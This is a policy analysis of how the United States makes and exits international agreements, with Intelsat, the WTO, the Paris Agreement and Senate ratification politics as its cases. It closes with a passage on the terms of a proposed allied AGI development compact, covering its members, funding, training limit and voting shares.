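Presidents have also made major commitments without seeking the two-thirds Senate vote that the disabilities convention failed to get. The United States agreed to share the Intelsat global satellite system in 1964, accepted binding World Trade Organization (WTO) rulings in 1994 and joined the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2016, each time by executive agreement. It later gave up control of Intelsat, disabled the WTO's appeals court and left the Paris Agreement twice.

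### Intelsat, 1964

Intelsat was an international organisation that owned the first global network of communications satellites. The United States could have built the network alone. It had a large technical lead, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). COMSAT, the private company Congress created to take part, had raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before any other country joined. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology.

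Washington had several reasons to share. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and the first man into space, but the United States led in communications satellites and wanted a quick victory there. American officials also hoped to win influence in developing countries, and a system imposed by one superpower would have been a poor way to do it. They feared that AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, would otherwise build a monopoly that served only rich countries. Satellites were also of little use without ground stations abroad, which required other governments' consent.

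The voting rules protected American control. Each member's votes matched its share of the investment, which depended on its expected use of the system. Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1 per cent, but the treaty text gives 61.0 (UK Foreign Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). The higher figure must be right, because the listed shares add up to 100 only with it. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17 per cent between them, and every founder's share would shrink in proportion. New members could therefore reduce the American share only to about 50.6 per cent (Forethought says 50.5).

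| Decision | Votes needed | Who could pass it in 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | A majority of votes cast | The United States |
| Fourteen major subjects, including satellite types, budgets, charges and large contracts | The American votes plus 12.5 | The United States with at least one European member |
| Some of those subjects, after 60 days without agreement | The American votes plus 8.5 | The United States with Canada, Australia and Japan |

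No combination of allies could outvote the United States, but allies acting together could block it on the fourteen major subjects. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

Members could also use inventions from Intelsat's development contracts in the satellite system without paying royalties. The agreement excluded inventions related to rockets, which could also carry nuclear warheads. The United States could therefore share commercial technology without sharing the military technology it wanted to withhold. Any member could leave on three months' notice.

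### How Congress authorised Intelsat

President Lyndon Johnson's administration did not need a new vote in Congress to join Intelsat. The agreement bound a government when it signed, unless it signed subject to later approval. The UK Foreign Office's copy lists the governments that approved the agreement later, and the United States is not among them, so the US signature was evidently enough.

The authority came from the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, in which Congress declared a policy of establishing a commercial satellite system "in conjunction and in cooperation with other countries" and required that a private corporation represent the United States in it. The president was to supervise the corporation's dealings with foreign governments and ensure "timely arrangements" for foreign participation. These provisions do not mention voting shares or a treaty organisation. *The Legal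 Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System* (Rein and Frank, 1989) nevertheless traces the authority for both the 1964 agreement and its 1971 replacement to the Act, and classifies the replacement as a congressional-executive agreement that Congress had authorised in advance.

An official interviewed for COMSAT's history project recalled a Senate filibuster against the Act. The senators who led it objected mainly to handing a publicly funded technology to a private company, and the Senate had to vote to end debate, which it had not done since 1927. Congress was therefore deciding who would own an American industry, and it paid less attention to the foreign share. The Act is useful evidence that a broad statute can support a large international project, but weaker evidence that Congress would knowingly give foreign partners a vote over such a project.

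### The 1973 settlement

The allies had accepted American dominance in 1964 on condition that everyone would negotiate permanent terms later. The interim agreement required the United States to call a conference on those terms, and talks began in 1969. The new terms took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the country used the system, and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat's own staff by 1979. They also made it easier for members to set up regional systems.

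According to Forethought, the United States had expected to lose ground. It had to negotiate but did not have to accept any particular text, because the interim agreement stayed in force until a permanent one replaced it. By 1973, the satellites were working and the United States had achieved most of its aims. A government that considered control vital to its security would probably have been much less willing to promise a second negotiation.

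Intelsat held a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade. From the 1980s, American regulators let competing satellites and cables take its traffic, and its members privatised it in 2001.

### The World Trade Organization, 1994

The World Trade Organization (WTO) can rule against the United States without an American vote. Under the trade agreement that preceded it, any country, including the loser, could stop a ruling from taking effect. From 1995 a ruling stood unless every WTO member agreed to reject it, which the winner was unlikely to do. The loser could appeal to an Appellate Body of seven people, three of whom heard each case. If the United States lost, it could still keep a law that broke the rules, but the winner could impose trade penalties on it.

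Bill Clinton submitted the WTO agreement to Congress as an ordinary bill. The House passed it by 288 votes to 146 on 29 November 1994, and the Senate by 76 to 24 two days later. Laurence Tribe, a constitutional lawyer, argued that it should have gone to the Senate as a treaty.

The Senate vote was well above two thirds, so the WTO agreement might also have been approved as a treaty. NAFTA would have failed as one, because it had passed the Senate by 61 to 38 a year earlier, five votes short of two thirds. The legislative route also helped the WTO agreement because Congress had adopted an expedited procedure that guaranteed a vote and allowed no amendments.

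Sovereignty was still a serious obstacle. Critics in both parties feared that foreign judges would strike down American environmental and safety laws. To address this, the implementing law provided that no WTO provision would have effect if it conflicted with a federal statute. It also allowed Congress to vote every five years on withdrawing its approval. The House rejected such proposals by 363 to 56 in 2000 and by 338 to 86 in 2005.

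Bob Dole, the Senate Republican leader, wanted more, so a week before the vote Clinton promised to support a panel of American judges that would review WTO rulings against the United States. If the panel found three rulings improper within five years, members of Congress could force a vote on leaving. Dole then backed the bill, but Congress never created the panel. Like the spending Barack Obama promised before the New START vote, the panel was something a president could not deliver without Congress.

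### How the United States disabled the Appellate Body

American officials came to believe that the Appellate Body was inventing obligations that no government had accepted, especially in cases about duties on unfairly cheap imports. Obama's administration opposed the reappointment of two Appellate Body members. From 2017 Donald Trump's administration blocked every appointment, and in December 2019 the body fell below the three members it needed to hear a case. Joe Biden's administration continued to block appointments.

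A country that loses at the first stage of a WTO dispute can now block the ruling by appealing to a body that has no members. The United States caused this by withholding its agreement to appointments, which needed the agreement of every WTO member. It did so without leaving the WTO, changing the WTO's text or asking Congress. Any joint body whose appointments need US agreement has the same weakness.

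### From Kyoto to Paris

In July 1997, five months before governments finished negotiating the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. The senators resolved that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or one that bound rich countries to new limits on emissions without also binding developing countries in the same period.

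The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits for rich countries only. Clinton's administration signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The Byrd–Hagel vote was not a vote on Kyoto, and some of the 95 senators might have supported the Protocol with changes. But the negotiators could tell from that vote in advance which terms would fail, and they agreed to those terms anyway.

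Obama's negotiators designed the Paris Agreement of 2015 to avoid needing a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Each country sets its own target for emissions and has no legal duty to meet it. The binding duties are mostly procedural, such as reporting emissions and submitting a new target every five years. Late in the talks, the Americans noticed that one sentence said rich countries "shall" cut emissions across their economies, and they had it changed to "should". When the Senate approved the UN's framework convention on climate change in 1992, its Foreign Relations Committee recorded that any later agreement on binding targets would need the Senate's consent. Because the Paris targets weren't binding, Obama could rely on the 1992 treaty, existing statutes and his own powers, and he brought the United States in by executive agreement in September 2016.

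The US commitment under the Paris Agreement was light enough to avoid a Senate vote, and it was also easy to abandon. Trump announced in 2017 that he would leave, but the agreement's notice rules delayed the exit until 4 November 2020. Biden rejoined in February 2021. Trump gave notice again on returning to office, and the United States left for the second time on 27 January 2026. Congress did not vote on either withdrawal or on the return.

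### Who can end an agreement

The Constitution doesn't specify how to leave a treaty, and in practice presidents decide. When Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without ruling on whether Carter needed the Senate's approval. Trump later left the INF Treaty, also without the Senate's approval.

The two-thirds vote therefore makes a treaty harder to enter than to leave. Hathaway has argued that presidents would find it harder to withdraw alone from a congressional-executive agreement than from a treaty, because both houses have written the agreement into a statute. Other scholars doubt this, since many agreements let a government withdraw on notice however it joined. The US withdrawal from the World Health Organization supports their doubt. The United States joined in 1948 under a joint resolution of Congress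 that reserved a right to leave on a year's notice, and Trump used that right to take the country out on 22 January 2026.

Earlier the same month Trump had ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations and agreements, including the 1992 climate convention, which did have the Senate's consent. Only parties to that convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president who wanted to rejoin the agreement would have to rejoin the convention first. Lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 consent would still be enough for that.

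Congress has tried to protect one treaty from a president acting alone. A provision of the defence bill that Biden signed in December 2023 forbids the president to withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty without either the approval of two thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. It also bars spending federal money on withdrawal. Its sponsors were Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, and Marco Rubio, who later became Trump's secretary of state.

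The provision may not stop a president from leaving NATO. In 2020 the Justice Department concluded that Congress could not make a president wait before leaving the Open Skies Treaty, because decisions on withdrawal belonged to the president. A court might again refuse to decide such a dispute. Even a president who stayed in NATO could decline to send forces, because Article 5 leaves each member to judge what action is necessary. The provision is more useful as a warning that Congress would resist withdrawal than as a guarantee to allies.

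### Do treaties last longer?

Some scholars have argued that treaties offer nothing that executive agreements do not. Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, tested this by measuring how long each kind of agreement stayed in force. The data cover 7,966 agreements from 1982 to 2012 that appeared in the State Department's annual list of agreements in force. About 5 per cent were treaties. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off the list, as 20 per cent did.

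The study used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers developed to compare how long patients live after different treatments. It estimates the hazard, meaning the risk that an agreement still in force will end in the next period. In the main model, the hazard at age *t* is

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

where h₀(t) is the underlying risk at that age, *x* is 1 for a treaty and 0 for an executive agreement, and β measures the difference between them. A negative β means that treaties are less likely to end. Nyarko added further terms to allow for the subject, the partner country, the president who signed and the president's strength in the Senate.

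Treaties lasted longer than executive agreements in every version of the model. For a typical agreement made in 1982, the estimated chance of ending by 2012 was 15 per cent for a treaty and 50 per cent for an executive agreement. Nyarko also split the agreements by the president's support in the Senate. A treaty's risk of ending was about 27 per cent of an executive agreement's when support was weak (β = −1.315) and about 31 per cent when it was stronger (β = −1.171). The difference fits the theory that a president who takes on a difficult Senate vote shows other countries a serious commitment. Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary, because every president in the period needed votes from the other party to pass a treaty.

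The difference is large, but it does not prove that the Senate's vote makes an agreement last. Presidents may choose the treaty form for promises they already expect to keep for decades, and the controls cannot fully account for this. Duration is also an imperfect measure of reliability, because an agreement that did its job and expired on schedule counts as ended, while one that a government ignored for years counts as in force.

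The comparison with congressional-executive agreements is weaker still, because the State Department's list does not separate them from sole executive agreements. Nyarko assumed that the shortest-lived tenth of agreements were all sole executive agreements and removed them, and treaties still lasted longer. But very few of the remaining agreements resembled the WTO agreement, which both houses debated and approved. The 15 and 50 per cent estimates are for a "typical" agreement, a defence agreement with Mexico, although only about 1 per cent of defence agreements in the data were treaties. The data also end before the withdrawals of the past decade.

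An ally would have some reason to prefer a treaty to an agreement made without the two-thirds vote, but less reason to think that either could stop a determined president from withdrawing.

### What Congress learns about other agreements

A president who makes an executive agreement must normally tell Congress. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 originally required the secretary of state to send Congress the text within 60 days after an agreement took effect. Congress tightened the rules in 2022, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains. The secretary must now report every month, give the legal authority for each agreement, and include non-binding commitments that could significantly affect foreign policy. Either party's leader on the House or Senate foreign affairs committee can also demand the text of a particular non-binding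 commitment. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to request the arrangements under which El Salvador was detaining people deported from the United States, and the State Department supplied the documents.

The reporting law leaves out non-binding commitments that the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies make under their own authorities, a gap that could be important for AI. Nixon (2026) reports in *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements in response to a lawsuit. Nixon also cites a government audit of 311 agreements and non-binding commitments reported between October 2023 and March 2025. Nearly a third reached Congress late, one almost five months after officials concluded it.

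Reporting alone does not give Congress a vote, but a separate 2015 law provides one for agreements on Iran's nuclear programme. The president must send Congress any such agreement, whether or not it is legally binding, and give members time to vote on a resolution of disapproval. Unlike in a treaty vote, the burden falls on opponents, who must pass the resolution and then override the president's veto. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to bring a resolution disapproving of Obama's nuclear deal with Iran to a final vote, two fewer than needed. The support of 42 senators was therefore enough to save the deal, though Trump abandoned it in 2018.

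The 2015 law came up again in June 2026, when Trump announced a memorandum with Iran. The two countries pledged to end their war and restart nuclear talks, but further fighting soon strained those pledges, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026) reported that senators from both parties said Congress had to review the memorandum. The law gave Congress 30 days after receiving the memorandum to vote against it. Trump said he was open to sending it to Congress, according to Pakistan Today's *Trump open to Congress review of Iran accord* (2026), while members demanded its full terms on sanctions and nuclear limits.

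Bridgeman (2026), in *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU*, argued that Congress should repeal the 2015 law, because the alternatives were to prolong the war or to ignore the law. Repeal would have let the memorandum go ahead lawfully, but it would also have given up one of the few statutes that guarantee Congress a chance to vote on a political commitment. By 24 August the memorandum had expired, as Benoit (2026) noted in *The U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding Has Expired. What Now?*

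## Which conditions separated success from failure

Thirteen agreements from the past century show which conditions might have separated success from failure. The first table gives the terms of six treaties the Senate approved, three agreements presidents made without a two-thirds vote, and four treaties that failed.

| Agreement | Senate result | Main constraint | US veto over joint decisions | Exit |
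|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter, 1945 | 89–2 | Carry out Security Council decisions | Yes | No clause |
| North Atlantic Treaty, 1949 | 82–13 | Help defend allies | Not needed, as each member chooses its response | One year's notice, after 20 years |
| Genocide Convention, 1986 | 83–11 | Make genocide a crime | Over World Court cases, by reservation | Every five years |
| INF Treaty, 1988 | 93–5 | Ban on a class of missiles, with inspections | Yes | Six months' notice |
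| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 74–26 | Ban, with inspections | No | 90 days' notice |
| New START, 2010 | 71–26 | Ceiling, with inspections | Yes | Ten-year term, three months' notice |
| Intelsat, 1964 | No vote on the text | Shared control of satellites | Yes | Three months' notice |
| World Trade Organization, 1994 | 76–24, as a bill | Binding trade rulings | No | Six months' notice |
| Paris Agreement, 2016 | No vote | Reporting, with voluntary targets | Not needed, as each country sets its own target | One year's notice, after three years |
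| League of Nations, 1920 | 49–35, failed | Protect members' borders and join boycotts | On most matters | Two years' notice, with obligations met |
| Nuclear test ban, 1999 | 48–51, failed | Ban, with inspections | No | Six months' notice |
| Law of the Sea, 2012 | No vote, 34 opposed | Shared seabed and binding rulings | Partial | One year's notice |
| Disabilities convention, 2012 | 61–38, failed | Equal treatment | Not needed, as the committee only advises | One year's notice |

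The second table covers the politics of the same agreements. A dash means a group's view was unclear or not prominent in the debate.

| Agreement | President's party | Military leaders | Industry | Price paid for support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | Democratic | — | — | Promise that Congress would approve any forces |
| North Atlantic Treaty | Democratic | — | — | Looser wording of Article 5 |
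| Genocide Convention | Republican | — | — | Eight conditions |
| INF Treaty | Republican | For | — | Little |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Democratic | For | Large chemical firms for | 28 conditions, two agencies abolished |
| New START | Democratic | For | — | $85 billion for the nuclear arsenal |
| Intelsat | Democratic | — | COMSAT for | None |
| World Trade Organization | Democratic | — | Mostly for | Promised panel to review rulings |
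| Paris Agreement | Democratic | — | — | None |
| League of Nations | Democratic | — | — | None |
| Nuclear test ban | Democratic | For, with safeguards | — | Research programme that already had funding |
| Law of the Sea | Both, over time | For | For | None |
| Disabilities convention | Democratic | — | For | 13 conditions |

### The veto and the size of the change

An American veto was neither necessary nor sufficient for an agreement to win approval. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention although an international council could let an inspection go ahead over American objections, and both houses of Congress accepted binding trade rulings. The Senate rejected membership in the League of Nations even though most decisions of the League's Council needed unanimity.

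The two successful agreements without a veto gave outsiders limited power. Chemical inspectors could examine a plant but could not make policy, and a country that lost a trade case could keep its law and accept penalties. No agreement in the tables let other governments outvote the United States on how it used its armed forces. Intelsat is a partial exception in technology, because its 1973 terms capped the American vote at 40 per cent, but only after the system was working.

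Supporters of several treaties argued that the United States was already doing what they required, but existing compliance did not reliably predict whether a treaty passed. The argument was largely true of the Chemical Weapons Convention and New START, which passed. It was even truer of the disabilities convention, which failed. The test ban also failed, although it would have continued a pause in testing that had already lasted seven years. The North Atlantic Treaty passed easily even though it broke with a long tradition of avoiding European alliances.

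*Why the United States Supports International Enforcement for Some Treaties* (Hovi and Skodvin, 2017) offers a more promising version of this condition. Drawing on five treaties and 14 interviews, it argues that the United States is most likely to support enforcement that would change other countries' behaviour a great deal and its own very little. The chemical weapons treaty fits, since the United States was already destroying its stockpile. The disabilities convention met only half the test, because its supporters could not demonstrate much change abroad. But the paper defines support as the position of the president's administration, so its argument does not directly explain Senate votes.

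Senators also worry that rivals will escape a limit that binds the United States. This fear hurt the test ban, and in 1997 it led to the 95–0 resolution against a climate agreement that exempted developing countries. It did not stop SALT I, the first strategic arms agreements with the Soviet Union. In 1972 Richard Nixon submitted one of them, a five-year limit on missile numbers, to both houses as an executive agreement. The Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2 and the House by 329 to 7, even though it left the Soviet Union with more missiles. But senators also passed an amendment calling for equal limits in the next treaty.

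How much the United States stood to lose by refusing a treaty separates the successes from the failures better than whether the treaty included a veto or matched existing policy. Without the Chemical Weapons Convention, American exporters would have faced trade restrictions. Without New START, American inspectors would have had no access to Russian bases. The United States kept most of what it already had when it refused the test ban, the Law of the Sea and the disabilities convention. The Genocide Convention is an exception, because the Senate approved it even though staying out for decades had done the country little harm beyond embarrassment.

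### Whose endorsement mattered

Military backing looks close to a requirement for arms control, but it did not guarantee success. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, supported the test ban in 1999 and the Law of the Sea in 2012, and both failed. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz reach the same conclusion about the chiefs in *The Ratification Premium*, and point out that presidents can appoint officers who share their views, which may make the chiefs' support less persuasive to senators.

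Business support has a similar record. Large companies backed the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Law of the Sea and the disabilities convention, but the Senate approved only the first. That was also the only one of the three whose rejection would have cost the companies existing sales.

Treaties have fared better when presidents involved senators of both parties early. Senators Tom Connally, a Democrat, and Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican, helped shape the UN Charter and the North Atlantic Treaty, and the Senate approved both. Woodrow Wilson took no senators to Paris, and the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles. But early access does not guarantee support. Jimmy Carter's administration gave senators access to the talks on SALT II, a treaty limiting American and Soviet nuclear forces. To please Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democratic senator, it let his protégé, General Edward Rowny, join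 the delegation. Rowny resigned just before the signing in June 1979, and Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

For most of the successful treaties, a sceptic or a hawk won changes and then supported the result, or at least stopped fighting it. Vandenberg did this in 1949, Jesse Helms with the Genocide Convention, Trent Lott in 1997 and Bob Corker in 2010. No comparable figure emerged for the test ban, the Law of the Sea or the disabilities convention. Bob Dole and John McCain, both prominent Republicans, already supported the disabilities convention and could not speak for its opponents. The pattern may exaggerate the influence of sceptics, because they are more likely to endorse a treaty that already looks set to pass.

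### Why some presidents pay more

A Democratic president backed every treaty in the tables that lost a Senate vote. Kreps and colleagues list 15 arms control agreements since 1945. Republican presidents signed nine, none of which drew more than six opposing votes in the Senate. Democratic presidents signed six. The Senate approved four of those, with 0 to 26 votes against, and rejected the test ban, while Carter withdrew SALT II. The agreements Democrats signed clearly met more opposition overall, though the difference in approval rates is not statistically significant.

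The paper explains the pattern with a game-theory model in which each politician *i* judges military spending by

U*ᵢ* = (1 − m_D) + g*ᵢ* × m_D / (m_D + m_F)

Here m_D is the share of the country's resources that goes to its military, and m_F is the rival's share. The first term is what remains for other uses. The second is the advantage that military strength brings, multiplied by g*ᵢ*, which is higher for hawks. If the rival's share stays fixed, the politician's preferred m_D is √(g*ᵢ*m_F) − m_F.

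Suppose the rival spends 10 per cent of its resources and the United States spends 15 per cent. A dove with g = 0.4 would want the United States to spend 10 per cent, while a hawk with g = 0.9 would want it to spend 20 per cent. The dove would cut spending even if the rival cut nothing, so senators can learn little from a dovish president's signature about whether a treaty is safe. A hawkish president would sign only if the rival were likely to comply.

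In the model, the president and an expert senator know whether the rival will comply, but the senator with the deciding vote does not. An endorsement from a hawkish expert can reassure other senators. The president can secure that endorsement with a side payment, usually more defence spending in an area the treaty does not cover. The endorsement is still informative because the expert would demand a larger side payment to support an unsafe treaty.

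Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of agreements. For SALT I, Nixon promised the Joint Chiefs that he would build a new submarine and a new bomber, which Henry Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do anyway". Carter faced larger demands over SALT II. Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom other senators trusted on defence, wanted military spending to grow by 4 to 5 per cent a year above inflation. Carter had asked for 3 per cent, and in December 1979 he agreed to about 4. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan later that month ended the bargaining.

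In the second pair, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia, although the treaty contained no new inspection rules. Barack Obama needed the $85 billion programme to win 71 votes for New START.

The pairs are not perfectly matched. SALT II limited more than SALT I did, and by 2010 Russia had invaded Georgia and the two American parties were further apart. Sincere hawkishness is also hard to tell from a wish to deny the president a victory, a difficulty acknowledged in the paper. Still, the four cases support the paper's main claim, that Democratic presidents can win consent for arms control but usually have to make larger concessions than Republican presidents do.

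In the chemical weapons case, Clinton's concessions to Helms secured only a vote on the treaty. A president may therefore have to make two sets of concessions, first to the person who controls the timetable and then to someone whose support will persuade colleagues. Concessions to one senator can also fail, as they did with Jon Kyl in 2010, unless the same package attracts others.

### Threats, conditions and exits

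A visible threat helped win Senate approval for the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949 and for Finland and Sweden to join the alliance in 2022. But in 1979 a Soviet threat helped keep the Senate from approving SALT II. Danger makes senators more willing to promise help to allies and less willing to trust an adversary. Agreements can also pass without a comparable threat, as the 1994 trade agreement and the Genocide Convention did.

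Ease of exit explains little about which agreements succeeded. Every agreement in the tables except the UN Charter allows withdrawal, including all four failures. New START's ten-year term made it less risky than the test ban, which had no end date, but the INF Treaty had no end date either and won 93 votes.

Conditions worked when supporters negotiated them with opponents, as they did for the Genocide Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Supporters wrote most of the 13 conditions on the disabilities convention themselves, so its opponents had little reason to defend the result.

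### The shortage of Senate time

Kelley and Pevehouse tested whether treaties stall because presidents and senators prefer to spend their time on other business. They collected 352 multilateral treaties since 1967 that the United States had signed and that needed the Senate's consent. Presidents sent 320 of them to the Senate, after an average of 1.8 years, and those treaties spent an average of two years there. The United States eventually ratified about three quarters of the 352.

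The study used survival analysis, as Nyarko did for the duration of agreements, to measure what speeds up or delays each stage. A treaty that required further legislation took about 40 per cent longer to win consent. Treaties also moved about 40 per cent more slowly outside presidential election years. On average, the Senate approved 8.5 multilateral treaties in a presidential election year and 4.2 in a year without national elections. Kelley and Pevehouse's explanation is that Congress passes little domestic legislation as a presidential election approaches, which leaves time for treaties.

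Presidents were also slower to send treaties when their own party held more seats in Congress. When the party's share of seats rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, the delay grew by nearly 25 per cent. A president with a large majority can pass domestic laws, so spending time on a treaty means giving up more domestic legislation. This is the study's most distinctive result, because one would expect presidents with more supporters to send treaties sooner.

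A lack of Senate time explains the fate of minor treaties better than it explains the famous defeats. Richard Lugar complained in 2009 that Senate leaders of both parties avoided forcing votes on treaties because the debates would take time from business with more domestic appeal. His explanation fits the Law of the Sea treaty in 2004 but not in 2012, when 34 senators had declared their opposition and more time for debate would not have been enough to overcome it. In 1999 Lott quickly found time for the test ban treaty because he expected to defeat it.

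### Ideology, institutions and interests

Ideology is the best predictor of how individual senators vote. In *Public Opinion and Senate Treaty Ratification*, Jeong (2020) asked whether senators also followed opinion in their states. No poll surveyed every state on New START, so Jeong used answers from 2,809 people in three national surveys to estimate how views varied with age, sex, race, education and state, then used census figures to estimate support in each state.

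A majority in every state favoured New START, from about 57 per cent in Arkansas and Oklahoma to about 80 per cent in Hawaii and Connecticut. Senators from more supportive states were more likely to vote yes. But once Jeong accounted for each senator's ideology, state opinion had no separate statistically significant effect. The same was true of the 1999 test ban vote. Jeong concludes that opinion matters indirectly, because voters choose senators who broadly share their outlook.

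The finding has two weaknesses. First, the ideology scores come from senators' other votes, so the finding partly shows that senators who vote together on most subjects also vote together on treaties. Second, 26 senators opposed New START even though most people in their states supported it. Those senators may still have represented their states' general conservatism.

Seven senators opposed the test ban and later supported New START, and five supported New START but rejected the disabilities convention. Ideology can't explain these differences, so the treaties' terms, their subjects or the concessions offered for ratification must have mattered to at least some of these senators.

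Thimm puts more weight on institutions. The study compares two treaties that the United States joined, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Convention against Torture, with two that it rejected, the landmine ban and the International Criminal Court. Thimm asks the same questions about each case and traces how decisions developed between the late 1970s and 2008. Thimm concludes that so many people in the American system can block a treaty that the main thing to explain is how the country joins any.

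Comparisons with other countries are consistent with this argument. Thimm cites a count by the legal scholar Nico Krisch of 38 United Nations treaties that more than half the world's states had ratified. The United States had ratified 63 per cent of them, compared with a global average of 76 per cent and 93 per cent for the Group of Eight large economies.

The arbitration treaty with Britain in 1897, the League of Nations in March 1920, the World Court in 1935 and the disabilities convention all won majorities in the Senate but fell short of the required two-thirds. The same rule applied to the treaties that passed, so it cannot explain why the Senate accepted some and rejected others. Thimm's comparison also leaves out treaties that give the United States special privileges, so it cannot test the value of a US veto.

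The explanations cover different parts of the record. The two-thirds rule explains why a majority was often not enough, and ideology predicts which senators were hardest to win over. National interests, endorsements and side payments help explain why some of the others agreed. Many treaties with few opponents waited for years because Senate time was scarce.

### Whether refusal is a failure

Some conservatives don't see an unratified treaty as a problem to solve. Groves, writing for the Heritage Foundation, argues that the framers required a two-thirds Senate vote so that the country would join only treaties with broad support in both parties. On this view, senators who block a treaty that subjects American law to international rules are doing their job. Groves adds that some treaties restrain only the countries that obey them. He thinks the Arms Trade Treaty, for example, would hinder American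 arms sales to allies while irresponsible exporters ignored it.

The constitutional part of this argument is sound. The Senate has no duty to approve what a president signs, and there were real questions about how far the League, the test ban and the Law of the Sea would limit American discretion. Groves also recommends that presidents consult senators before and during negotiations, and the successes of 1945 and 1949 support that recommendation.

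The weaker step is the claim that a treaty's lack of broad bipartisan support indicates that the American people do not back it. Two thirds of the Republican senators who voted on New START opposed it, although by Jeong's estimates majorities in every state favoured it. Those majorities are limited evidence of public support, however, because 83 per cent of respondents in a December 2010 Pew survey, cited by Kreps and colleagues, had heard little or nothing about the treaty.

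Critics say that American refusals to ratify treaties damage the country's standing abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations' *On International Treaties, the United States Refuses to Play Ball* calls the reluctance to ratify a "chronic impairment" to US credibility and influence. *How American Treaty Behavior Threatens National Security* (2008) argues that unratified treaties and American reservations have caused confusion and anger among allies as well as rivals. A former State Department legal adviser, quoted by Kelley and Pevehouse, said that negotiating partners had no confidence that the Senate would approve a controversial treaty.

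This damage is real but hard to measure. It is a stronger argument against signing agreements that have little chance in the Senate than for approving any particular treaty, since it does not show that the treaty deserved approval. Groves and his critics could agree on this, because a president who learns before signing that 34 senators firmly oppose a treaty can renegotiate or stop.

### How far the comparison can go

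Thirteen cases are too few to show how much each of the nine conditions mattered. Even if each condition were simply present or absent, there would be 512 possible combinations, and several conditions tend to occur together. Military leaders, for instance, are more likely to endorse a treaty that lets them keep the weapons they want.

The sample also leaves out treaties that never reached the Senate, including 32 of the 352 in Kelley and Pevehouse's data. The conditions that appear to produce success may partly be conditions that lead a president to submit a treaty.

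Republican senators' support for security treaties under Democratic presidents has generally fallen. Among Republicans who voted, 74 per cent supported the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949 and 76 per cent supported the limited test ban of 1963, compared with 53 per cent for the Chemical Weapons Convention, 7 per cent for the 1999 test ban and 33 per cent for New START. The model of Kreps and colleagues implies that such polarisation forces a Democratic president to make larger concessions to win ratification, which may outweigh the treaty's value to the president. But support has not fallen for every security commitment. In 2022, under a Democratic president, only one senator voted against admitting Finland and Sweden to NATO.

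## What an allied AGI compact would require of the United States

An agreement that gave allies a binding say over AGI would have to settle who votes on what, who pays and who holds the finished models. The most detailed plan for an allied project is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which adapts the Intelsat satellite agreement of 1964 and includes a draft treaty in plain English. The core idea, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to give allies influence over a few decisions and leave daily control to the United States.

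The author calls the plan tentative and its specifics "almost certainly off-base", and does not intend to develop it further. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the author reports having since become more hesitant about such a project. One reason is a greater chance that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. The plan's terms are still concrete enough to compare with past treaties.

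### Members, money and the limit on training

The draft has nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share secret intelligence, and advanced chip production depends on the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The draft leaves out Taiwan, the main producer of AI chips, in the hope that China will join later. Other countries and very large companies could buy shares.

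Founders would invest in proportion to their shares, and the United States would have 52 per cent. The author expects the largest training run, the computation that produces a model, to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Congress would have to appropriate at least $520 billion for the American contribution to a project of that size. The other eight founders together would pay at least $150 billion.

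Under the draft treaty, nobody in a member country could train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations unless the project approved and could verify that the model would not be able to automate much of AI research. This is narrower than the plan's summary, which describes a ban on all frontier training outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI. Their American competitors would need the project's permission to train models above the limit.

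Countries outside the project that accepted the limit and did not attack members would be "in good standing". They would receive some of the profits, access to models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off AI-related trade with all other countries, much as the League Covenant required its members to boycott aggressors.

### The voting arithmetic

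Countries vote according to the shares they hold. The United States has 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders together have 15 per cent. Countries in good standing together receive 10 per cent, and the remaining 23 per cent is for sale in stages. Companies and individuals can buy shares but cannot vote.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). They include which company builds the models, what limits to put on a model's goals, when to deploy it, whether to release its weights, and any change to the treaty.

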